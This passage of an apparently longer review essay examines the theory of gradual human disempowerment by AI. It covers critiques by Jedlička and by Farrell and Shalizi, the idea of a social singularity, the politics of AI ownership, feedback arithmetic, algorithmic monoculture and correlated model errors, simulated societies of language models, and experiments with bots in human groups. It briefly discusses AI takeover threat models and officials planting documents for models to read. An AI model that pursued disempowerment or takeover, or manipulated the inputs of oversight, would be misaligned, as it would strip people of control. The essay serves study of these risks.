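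Such differences may not make the world safer. Suppose that the United States, China and Europe each have an independent, even chance of letting AI disempower their people. If global disempowerment requires all three to do so separately, its probability is one in eight. If one bloc's choice forces the other two to follow, it is seven in eight. Germany could give up its reactors without losing its independence, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a country could give up AI as safely, and Jedlička's examples don't settle whether it could.

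The last two mechanisms come from psychology. Attachment is the lasting bond that people, especially children, form with whoever cares for them. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Adults have responded to much cruder machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, reported that his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

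Reactance is the urge to recover a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. An AI carer or tutor that many people love could seem controlling to others, and so add members to both of Jedlička's blocs. This is the most speculative of the mechanisms, because a child's fondness for a robot is far from a political movement, and Jedlička acknowledges that nobody has conclusive evidence of AI replacing human relationships in the long term.

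### A social break before the technical one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical moment when AI advances so fast that it transforms the human condition. Jedlička argues that social upheaval could come before the technology, whereas most writers assume it would come with it or after it. A "social singularity" is a break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. It occurs when people's reactions become strong enough to redirect how companies and governments build, use or regulate AI, which would take more than an ordinary protest or a delayed law.

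Such a break could stop the technology from arriving, making the prediction of a singularity self-defeating. It could also fail, with the warnings ignored and the technology arriving anyway. Or it could speed up the technology's arrival, because governments and investors who think a decisive technology is close have reasons to try to get it first.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, give a small example of how expectations about AI can affect decisions. Soon after Donald Trump's second election victory, one of them asked somebody close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project for cutting the US government, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, would arrive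 in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. One conversation is weak evidence of why anyone lost a job, but it shows how an institution could remove people because of a forecast, before any machine was able to replace them. That would be closer to gradual disempowerment than to a cure for it.

The idea is also hard to test. Jedlička sets no threshold for how much redirection counts, so a critic could call almost any large change in AI policy a social singularity or refuse to. Jedlička thinks the timing of a social singularity is probably unpredictable because, as Granovetter's crowds illustrate, revolutions surprise even the people taking part in them.

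Jedlička acknowledges other limits of the critique. It offers no systematic procedure for turning the mechanisms into scenarios and doesn't specify under what conditions each one would be decisive. It also doesn't rule out an attempted takeover by AI systems, which could happen whatever the public was doing. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time until a revolution broke out, and that a failed uprising could leave the existing order stronger than before.

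These concessions weaken the claim that the gradual scenarios are unlikely. Any detailed story about the future is unlikely, because it can go wrong at every step. The risk depends on the combined probability of all the paths that end with people powerless, and Jedlička doesn't estimate how many of the new paths end that way.

### Whether resistance would still work

Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work only while employers and governments need people, and that AI would remove this need. On this view, the Luddites and the Swing rioters are poor guides to the future, because even these defeated workers lived in an economy that depended on their labour.

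Some history supports the reply. Freestone, in *The perennial alignment problem*, recalls Aristotle's observation that the ordinary men who rowed Athens's warships gained political power because the city's defence depended on them. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, during a war effort that depended on both. Freestone also cites the political scientist Michael Ross's finding that oil-producing states are 50 percent more likely to have autocratic rulers. These cases fit the theory, but others fit it less well. New Zealand's women, for example, won the vote in 1893, in peacetime. Usefulness seems to help people gain power, but it isn't the only way to gain it.

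A forum post, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, makes the military part of the argument more concrete. Robot soldiers might obey orders that human ones would balk at, and identifying dissenters could become easy. But the post also suggests that lone hackers and saboteurs might still disrupt large systems after mass protest had become easy to ignore. So AI might weaken protest while making sabotage more effective. That isn't very comforting, since a saboteur can shut down a power station but can't easily make a government listen to voters, and attacks would give the state a reason to tighten control.

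In a 2025 post, *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit complains that people answer the theory by passing the problem from the economy to the state, then to culture and back again. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but he argues that a falling need for people weakens all these institutions at the same time. The same objection applies to the claim that "society" will fight back, unless those who make it specify who will fight and with what.

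People might also not want to fight. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge culture, so if AI changed those preferences gradually, nobody would need to feel a loss. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a different route to passivity, in which citizens who can't understand or contest automated decisions become resigned or resist only in scattered acts, while officials treat criticism as a challenge to their authority. If these mechanisms are real, the process itself could make the public passive, and Jedlička is wrong to treat that passivity only as a careless assumption.

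Polls and local votes show that the processes described in the gradual scenarios have not stopped people from objecting to AI so far. The argument from culture is especially hard to test because its supporters can take silence as confirmation. Widespread objection should count against it, at least for now.

The reply works against Jedlička's objection only if resistance starts late. A revolt that began after AI had replaced most workers and soldiers would probably be much weaker than past revolts. Resistance that began earlier would still have the tools of past revolts, and Jedlička argues that people can act on expected harm before it arrives. But if wages collapsed only near the end of automation, as in the simplified model of Kulveit and colleagues, workers would have the strongest material grievance when they had the least power. Early resistance would therefore have to be motivated by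 fear of the future, or by other grievances such as surveillance, higher electricity bills and the loss of particular trades.

Resistance may also contribute to the powerlessness it is meant to prevent, because a government frightened by mass protest has an extra reason to replace soldiers who might side with the crowd. Jedlička's mechanisms make a smooth, quiet slide into powerlessness less likely, but whether they also make powerlessness itself less likely would depend on when people resist.

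### AI as a social technology

Jedlička accepts that AI might one day be able to run much of society. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi attack that assumption. They regard the singularity as a science-fiction myth from the 1990s that has taken over serious debate, and say that if there was a singularity, it began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution.

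A social technology, in this argument, is a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy are older examples. All of them depend on coarse-graining, complexity scientists' term for summarising something complicated by keeping a few features and discarding the rest. A price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, and a census category summarises very different lives. On this view, a language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of human writing. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is indirectly dealing with the thousands of people who have written such letters.

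Every summary leaves things out, and the omissions usually hurt some people more than others. In 19th-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with bad so that it just qualified for the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed, but found it hard to explain how a technical-looking system was being used to cheat them. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar but worse trouble with AI, because even a model's builders often can't tell which features it has kept.

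The essay applies this mainly to government, arguing against the hope, or fear, that AI will replace officials with a machine that carries out the leader's wishes perfectly. Farrell explained in a post about a lecture version of *AI as Social Technology* that the plan had been to cover markets and democracy too, but bureaucracy alone took more than 10,000 words.

Their main objection is that many of the decisions officials make have no correct answer. During the Depression, the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. No calculation could determine how much of one was worth how much of the other. A language model will produce an answer when asked, but there is no agreed way to score that answer and so no general way to train a model to do better. Statistical models also sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to do well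 on common ones, whereas a good official can notice that a case is odd and rethink the rule.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI would give dictators complete control. Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, so officials manipulated the growth figures. If the leaders turn to reports written by language models, the officials can plant documents for the models to read. Dictatorships also suppress the open dissent that a system would need as training data to predict unrest.

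If all this is right, it weakens the step in gradual disempowerment where AI becomes a substitute for people in almost every role, but by less than it seems. The claim that nobody can optimise a trade-off also applies to human officials. Somebody still has to choose, and a government could let an AI system choose because it was fast and cheap, even if it chose no better than people had. Disempowerment only requires replacements that the people in charge will accept, and the conversation about DOGE suggests that some of them may accept poor ones.

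Farrell and Shalizi's comparison of AI to a bureaucracy is not reassuring. By their own account, provincial officials in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. They describe markets and bureaucracies as regularly indifferent to the people inside them, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

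### The argument after the autumn of 2026

Farrell and Shalizi built on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier article they wrote with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. In it, they wrote that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents", and that more data and computing power would not change this. They compared the models to library catalogues. They allowed that other AI systems might become more like agents some day, but treated that as a separate question.

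The comparison with a library catalogue fits less well now. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* A library catalogue does not pursue goals or prove new theorems. Because the result was new, the warning that these systems do badly with anything really new also needs qualifying.

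The argument about government holds up better. A computer can check a proof, so a system can make millions of attempts and detect when one succeeds, but there is no similar check for whether a welfare office has balanced speed and fairness correctly. Progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will make such judgements well. It is stronger evidence against assuming that AI will remain a passive instrument, and a threat model for today's systems has to include what AI agents do as well as what people do with summaries.

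In *How should social science think about AI?*, Farrell (2026) kept to the original view that September, arguing that AI is one more shock in the long industrial revolution and that much of the month's alarm rested on misleading metaphors. Farrell was more interested in the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Farrell thought the dispute showed how predatory the relationship between AI companies and academic researchers could become. That is a fair use of the social-technology approach, which is useful for identifying who gains and who loses. But it doesn't justify Farrell's further wish to move debate away from whether AI will transform the human condition. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that they didn't set out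 to test that possibility.

Other sociologists start from the possibility that these critics would set aside. The *Current Sociology* article *A sociology without humans* treats the spread of AI and the huge investment in systems "capable of greater and greater agency" as reasons for sociological reflection.

### AI as a political project

*Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a reply to Farrell and Shalizi in Compact, asks why the singularity has been so successful if it is a myth. One possible answer is that the myth is useful to the people who own the technology. Gane and Burrows (2026) argue in *Sociology and the Politics of AI* that AI has become the infrastructure of a political project to give a wealthy few a way out of democratic society.

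They find the plan in *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book by the investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former newspaper editor William Rees-Mogg. The book predicted that automated agents would replace stable jobs, that states would withdraw from welfare and health care, and that the rich would move their wealth beyond the reach of voters. The investor Peter Thiel, who backed OpenAI and co-founded the data company Palantir, has called it the most influential book he has read and wrote a preface for a 2020 edition.

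Gane and Burrows call the book a hyperstition, the philosopher Nick Land's word for a fiction that helps to bring about what it describes. This is the same idea as Jedlička's self-fulfilling belief, but here the believers have billions of dollars to spend on it. The mechanism Gane and Burrows describe is also a form of lock-in, in which a public agency buys a private system, comes to depend on it, and only later discovers how little control it has. Their examples include two Palantir contracts, one with Britain's National Health Service, initially worth £330 million, and one for a US immigration enforcement platform, worth $30 million.

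Gane and Burrows trace shared ideas and show that events are consistent with them, but they do not claim that the ideas caused the events. This caution is necessary, because a company would want a £330 million contract whatever its founder read. They also report a fact that complicates their argument. In his preface, Thiel describes AI as a centralising and even communist technology, and names cryptocurrency as the real means of escape. Gane and Burrows answer that he invests in AI anyway, which is true, but one would expect the same of somebody who simply wanted to make money.

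Gane and Burrows write about democracy rather than extinction, so their account is most relevant to the route to catastrophe in which a few people gain extreme and lasting power. It also suggests who might oppose a remedy. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose influence without anyone wanting them to, so a government that understood the problem might face few committed opponents. But if Gane and Burrows are even partly right, some very rich people would see the loss of democratic control as a success and would spend money to defend it.

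## Mathematical models and simulated societies

Kasirzadeh expects the harms from AI to compound, while Jedlička expects people to push back. Both claims are about feedback, and simple arithmetic shows which measurements are needed to choose between them.

Suppose a false rumour leads 100 customers to take their savings out of a bank, and each withdrawal frightens other customers into doing the same. Let g, the gain of the loop, be the number of new withdrawals that each withdrawal causes in the next round. The rumour causes 100 withdrawals, then 100g more, then 100g², and so on. For a disturbance of size 1, the total is

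1 + g + g² + g³ + ... = 1/(1 − g)

as long as g lies between −1 and 1. If g = 0.5, the total is 2, so the rumour ends up causing 200 withdrawals. If g = 0.9, the total is 10, or 1,000 withdrawals. A negative gain means that each round partly reverses the one before, for instance because the bank reassures people and some of them bring their money back. With g = −0.5 the total is about 0.67, or 67 withdrawals.

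At g = 1, every round adds another 100 withdrawals. Above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the total grows without limit in the model, though in a real bank it stops when the money runs out. Early on, it is hard to tell a gain just below 1 from a gain just above it. After two rounds of reaction, a gain of 0.9 has produced 271 withdrawals and a gain of 1.1 has produced 331. But the first total never passes 1,000, whereas the second passes it in the seventh round.

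The outcome therefore depends on the size and sign of g, and when g is near 1, even a small error in measuring it matters a lot, since raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total. The formula also makes Jedlička's objection precise. If a positive loop of 0.9 and a negative loop of −0.5 act on the same quantity, the net gain is 0.4 and the total is about 1.7, so an analyst who forgot the negative loop would overestimate the damage sixfold. But if the positive loop had a gain of 1.6, the same negative loop would leave a net gain of 1.1, and the damage would still grow without limit. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Jedlička estimates g for a real society. The formula also treats g as constant, although a government can lower it during a bank run by guaranteeing deposits.

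Algorithms can increase polarisation in one system and reduce it in another. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by 22 researchers who study society with methods from physics, argues that researchers should find out which designs and user responses amplify polarisation and which damp it, and that proving algorithms cause polarisation in general is not enough.

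### Many decisions, one algorithm

The manifesto also describes a "diversity paradox". Recommender systems can widen the range of each person's choices while narrowing the range across the whole population, because everybody branches out to the same kinds of things. Algorithmic monoculture raises a similar problem for institutions.

The effect on candidates depends on whether employers' errors coincide, as it does for borrowers when lenders share a scoring model. If five employers each wrongly reject 5 percent of good candidates, the chance that all five reject the same one is about 1 in 3.2 million when their errors are independent and 1 in 20 when they all use one system, a monoculture. Good candidates average 0.25 wrong rejections over five applications in both cases, but under monoculture the rejections all fall on the same people. Out of a million good candidates, 50,000 would be rejected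 by all five employers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that even employers can lose by sharing a more accurate system. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

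The proof rests on two assumptions. One is that a fresh opinion has value. A committee with two posts to fill could hire the top two names on its list, or it could hire the first, meet again the next day and draw up a new list for the second post. The model assumes that the new list gives a better second hire on average. The other assumption is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival has chosen badly. The argument then runs as follows:

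1. Suppose the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own evaluator, because a fresh list beats second place on a shared one.
2. Raise the algorithm's accuracy until that firm no longer cares which it uses. If both firms now use the algorithm, each does as well as it would with a human evaluator against a rival with the algorithm.
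3. A firm with a human evaluator would do better still if its rival had one too, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.
4. Both firms would therefore gain by going back to people.
5. Make the algorithm very slightly better again. Now each firm prefers it whatever the other does, and both are still worse off than if neither had used it.

Traffic engineers know a similar result as Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

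The paradox can always arise in one standard model of ranking errors, but in another, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples are small. In one, the firms' hires are about 4 percent worse than they would be with human evaluators, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets a value of 0.551 instead of 0.552. The model measures only the quality of the people hired, so "worse off" here refers only to employers.

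*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, when every firm pursues its own interest, the total value of the hires is still at least half of the best achievable. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier paper.) The guarantee requires that no hire has a negative value and that each source is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. If sources can violate the second condition without restriction, the loss from firms pursuing their own interests has no upper limit. A shared system with a strong bias against some group, the kind that critics of monoculture worry about most, could violate this condition.

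A 4 percent loss in the quality of new staff is a smaller danger than a shared system failing everywhere at once under conditions its builders did not anticipate. Kleinberg and Raghavan deliberately left such shocks out of their model to show that monoculture can do harm without them.

### How alike language models are

Employers who buy models from different companies might still get much the same judgement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of questions, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often. More worryingly,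 so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate real CVs against real job descriptions and then simulated a labour market. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview from any firm. If the firms had picked interviewees at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, however.

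A second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, had more mixed results. When every firm used the same model, the firms hired less well, but the applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, because somebody with one offer usually had several to choose from. Sending out many applications also helped less. Applicants who sent thirty instead of one were about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used one model. In the markets that used language models, firms did best when they used the latest models from several companies. These models made similar mistakes, but fewer of them.

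Researchers disagree about how much of the agreement should be called monoculture. Agreement easily exceeds a baseline of random guessing, because some questions are hard for everybody. Jo, Garg and Raghavan, two of whom had worked on the studies just described, reanalysed the same kind of data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) and allowed questions to differ in difficulty. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

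That doesn't settle the matter, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty is how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation was indistinguishable from noise, since any question that all of them missed counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect where it is most complete. The cause makes no difference to a rejected applicant, but it matters for the remedy, because buying from a different company won't help with a case that is hard for every model.

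Correlated errors also reduce the value of a second opinion. If N forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters they are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand to fewer than 1.5. A market of ten such agents got 67.6 percent of its questions right, slightly fewer than one agent alone.

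Using models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Part of the correlation is an artefact of measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. The models were also older and much less accurate than the site's human forecasters.

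Spiro then checked whether the humans had begun to copy the models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so its result is weak evidence that no copying took place.

The best-known evidence on questions without a right answer comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests. Replies from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a computer-scored scale where 1 means practically the same content. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced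 the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that a high similarity score may only show that two replies are on the same subject. Using Jiang and colleagues' own data, they compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them passed 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence. There is still an effect, because Jiang and colleagues' original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also confirmed that models often compare time to a river. Rivers appeared in 80 percent of the time metaphors they collected from 15 newer models.

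But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often a group of people would make the comparison if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers. That result is ominous too, though nobody can quantify it.

These studies give good reason to doubt that three AI systems provide three independent checks. They don't show how often all the systems would fail together in a real emergency, because working with exam questions, CVs and metaphors is very different from handling an attack on a power grid.

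### Societies of language models

Researchers cannot stage an emergency in a real society, so they build artificial ones. In a traditional agent-based model, each simulated person follows a few rules written by the programmer. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that even a slight preference for neighbours of one's own group can produce heavily segregated neighbourhoods. The people in such models can trade, move house or betray each other, but Castelle (2026) notes in *Is Language Social Action?* that they never speak.

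In a generative social simulation, language models generate the behavior of the simulated people. Castelle describes an early example from 2023, a small virtual town called Smallville, and compares it with the computer game *The Sims*. A character in the game has needs, such as hunger, represented as numbers, and meets them by choosing among nearby objects. A resident of Smallville starts with a paragraph of memories, and a language model then generates everything the resident does as text.

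In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) built one of the largest such societies, with more than 10,000 agents and about five million interactions. Each agent has a fixed profile, including age, education and personality, and a changing state made up of its emotions, finances and relationships. Psychological theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs link that state to what the agent does next, for example going to work, shopping or calling a friend. The simulated environment has a city for agents to move around in, an economy and a social network. Researchers can interview or survey the agents, or change the rules they live under.

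The team tried the system on political polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income, a hurricane and urban sustainability. They report that the results matched what happened in the real world. If that held generally, a government could try out a policy on simulated citizens before introducing it.

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg used a simpler design in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). They built a bare platform on which language models could post, repost and follow each other. It soon developed three familiar problems of social media: users clustered with their own political side, a small elite got most of the attention, and posts by extreme users spread furthest. Six proposed remedies, including chronological feeds, brought modest improvements at best and made some things worse. The result suggests that these problems may come partly from how people react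 and whom they follow, and that a better ranking algorithm wouldn't fix them.

However, Törnberg has also become one of the method's sharpest critics. *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* (Törnberg and Uitermark, 2026) cites a review of such simulations in which he and Larooij argued that it is extremely hard to show that they match real-world mechanisms, and that a simulation that looks lifelike may still be wrong. In Schelling's model, anyone can say why an agent moved house, because the programmer wrote the rule. When a language model makes the decision, the reason lies somewhere among billions of numbers, so the simulation is more realistic but much less useful as an explanation.

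They also warn of "theory leakage". Language models are trained on a great deal of published social science, so an agent may recognise its situation and reproduce the published result. This problem applies to Törnberg's own platform, since the models that formed echo chambers had certainly been trained on text about them. It also weakens AgentSociety's best evidence, because leakage would also produce a match with well-known findings. A more convincing test would be to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has yet run.

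Monoculture is another problem. If one model simulates 10,000 citizens, they may hold far fewer than 10,000 independent opinions, and an overly uniform public could panic or agree much more readily than a real one. Kertész and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the method, write that synthetic agents "are not validated representations of humans". For now, these simulations are better for suggesting how a catastrophe might unfold than for estimating its probability.

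### Whether society has laws

An older disagreement about whether mathematics can describe society underlies these technical problems. The sociology journal *Sociologica* published a debate on the question in August 2026. The term "social physics" goes back to the 19th century, when Auguste Comte hoped to find laws of society as reliable as those of astronomy.

Törnberg and Uitermark think the hope is mistaken. They grant that anthills and societies both show emergent effects, but argue that human societies are also complex because they are made of meanings. A nation or a currency exists only while people believe in it. People can also learn about any regularity scientists discover and change their behaviour in response, whereas in a physical system "the components do not read the papers written about them". (Language models are trained on papers about society, which is how theory leakage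 comes about.) Törnberg and Uitermark conclude that there can be no social laws in the strong sense. They add that social physics has found nothing comparable to Newton's laws in almost two centuries.

Another contributor, Pardo-Guerra, criticises the ideal from the opposite side. As Marres summarises the argument, physicists themselves have largely replaced deterministic laws with probabilistic ones, so social physics imitates a science that no longer exists.

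The modellers reply that they aren't looking for such laws. Kertész and colleagues, whose manifesto appeared in October, seek regularities that hold under stated conditions rather than "immutable laws". They accept that people react to predictions, and admit that researchers have assumed that the users of one platform represented a whole nation. Still, models that treat a dense crowd somewhat like a flow of grains have helped engineers plan escape routes from theatres and stadiums, and a person caught in a crush can't get out of it by knowing the theory.

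Simple models can also show which details matter. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review mathematical models in which a small share of bots that always cooperate is enough to sustain cooperation in a whole population. Whether this works depends partly on how strongly people imitate whoever is doing best, which may help explain why experiments with such bots have had mixed results. Han and colleagues concede that most of these models treat every bot as independent, although one company may own them all, which would make them more like one powerful participant than many small ones.

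The dispute is therefore narrower than it looks, since hardly anyone in it defends universal laws. The argument from meaning is strongest against long forecasts. The formula for feedback holds whatever a bank's customers believe, but their beliefs determine the value of g, and a value measured in 2026 may be useless by 2036. This makes confident predictions hard to defend, whether they are of gradual disempowerment or of society correcting itself.

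Törnberg and Uitermark also object that both the old simulations and the new ones include little about power, institutions and inherited inequality. Modellers have so far only promised to address this. Kertész and colleagues agree that modellers have usually placed their agents in a fixed network, and they want the next generation of models to include how institutions create such networks and how people contest them. Gradual disempowerment is about how institutions change, so a simulation that takes them as given can't test it.

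## Experiments with people and algorithms

Experiments study real people instead of simulated ones, but they usually assign individuals to groups at random, which can hide collective effects. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and a researcher gives 50 of them, chosen at random, a chatbot that improves their applications. Seven of the jobs go to applicants with the chatbot and three to applicants without it, so the chatbot seems to raise a person's chance of getting a job from 6 percent to 14 percent. But if all 100 had used it, there would still have been ten jobs, and everyone's chance would have been 10 percent, the same as if nobody had used it.

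The comparison misleads because the two halves compete for the same jobs, so helping one half hurts the other. To find out how chatbots affect a labour market, the researcher would need to choose at random which of many separate markets got the chatbot. Each market would count as one observation, however many people were in it.

Knowing individual psychology well doesn't solve the problem. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the example of anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on a number one has just seen. False listing prices sway even estate agents' valuations of houses. Despite this effect, real auctions that start lower can end higher, probably because a low starting price attracts more bidders. In 1969 the sociologist Morris Zelditch asked whether one could study an army in a laboratory, and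 concluded that it was more realistic to study the smaller processes inside it. The internet has since made experiments with much larger groups affordable.

### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. This gave them eight histories of the same market, whereas a real market has only one. Salganik later pointed out in *Create zero variable cost data*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, that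 each data point took about 700 people.

In every world where people could see the counts, the songs' success was more unequal than among visitors who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. "Lockdown", by the band 52Metro, came first in one world and 40th in another. The songs that independent listeners liked best never did very badly, and the ones they liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Better information about the songs or the listeners would not have removed this uncertainty, because the worlds had identical songs and indistinguishable listeners.

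The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order and then in a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which is about the simplest recommender system possible. With the list, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. That comparison is less reliable than the one between worlds, because the two versions ran one after the other and the share of women among the visitors rose from 36 to 74 percent. To address this, Salganik and Watts ran the list version again with 2,930 people, most of them 35 or older and only 38 percent of them women, and got similar results.

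Anyone who lived in one of these worlds would have seen a clear hit and could easily have explained why it deserved to win. An analyst who studies how one country has adopted AI is in a similar position. A good or bad outcome there is weak evidence of what would happen if the same technology spread again from the same starting point. But countries can copy each other's remedies, whereas the Music Lab worlds were isolated from each other, and nobody in them had a reason to organise against a song. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics, than on their website.

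### Three bots in a network of twenty

The algorithm in Music Lab only counted and sorted. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) let algorithms join as players. They recruited 4,000 people and placed them in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Every player chose green, orange or purple and could see only the colours of their direct neighbours. A group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Each group had up to five minutes, and the players' pay depended on how quickly they succeeded.

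Groups often got stuck with a clash somewhere, even though each player had picked the best available colour given the neighbours' choices. The only way out was for somebody to make things worse temporarily, which few people do willingly when money is at stake.

In most of the networks, three bots replaced three of the human players, and the remaining players weren't told. Depending on the version, the bots picked a colour at random 0, 10 or 30 percent of the time. Otherwise, they chose the colour that produced the fewest clashes with their neighbours. Shirado and Christakis also varied whether the bots held the best-connected, least connected or random positions.

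All-human groups solved the puzzle in 20 of 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups with bots that acted randomly 10 percent of the time and were placed in the centre of the network solved it in 17 of 20 games, with a median of 103 seconds, about 56 percent less time. The bots helped most with the hardest puzzles. They also reduced lasting clashes between people who had no direct link to a bot, because the bots' neighbours became more willing to experiment and this change spread. Bots that never acted randomly made the people around them more rigid, while bots that did so 30 percent of the time made the whole network unstable.

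The evidence is weaker than the figure of 4,000 participants suggests, because the unit of analysis is the group and each version had only 20 groups. One of the nine combinations of randomness and position clearly beat the all-human groups. If the bots had no effect, a result that strong would occur by chance about 1.5 percent of the time in a single comparison, and more often across nine. In a further experiment with 20 networks, players who knew that bots were present solved the puzzle about as fast as those who had not been told, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

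Shirado and Christakis later tested bots that intervened in people's choice of partners (*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, 2020). In their experiment, people played a game in which they decided whether to contribute to a common good. Cooperation usually decays in this game, but with the bots it rose from 60.4 to 79.4 percent.

These bots were far simpler than language models, so the results may not carry over. The useful bots helped because they sometimes did what no sensible player would do. Bots that made a few mistakes helped the group more than bots that made none, which is an uncomfortable result for risk assessment. A language model that gives the most plausible answer each time might behave more like the bots that were never random, and since different models tend to give similar answers, adding more of them might not help. However,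 a developer who knew about the problem could add randomness on purpose.

### How an AI enlarged a small bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how a bias passes from people to a machine and back. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people gave that answer 53 percent of the time. They then trained an image-recognition program on these answers. Finally, new participants judged sets of faces, saw the program's answer to each and could change their own.

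In a comparison chain, people replaced the program. They saw the original participants' answers and then judged faces themselves, and their judgements went to the last group.

| Share of sets judged "more sad" (correct: 50 percent) | AI in the middle | People in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Original participants | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Those who learned from them | 65.3 | 54.8 |
| New participants before contact | 49.9 | 50.6 |
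| New participants during contact, on average | 56.3 | 51.5 |

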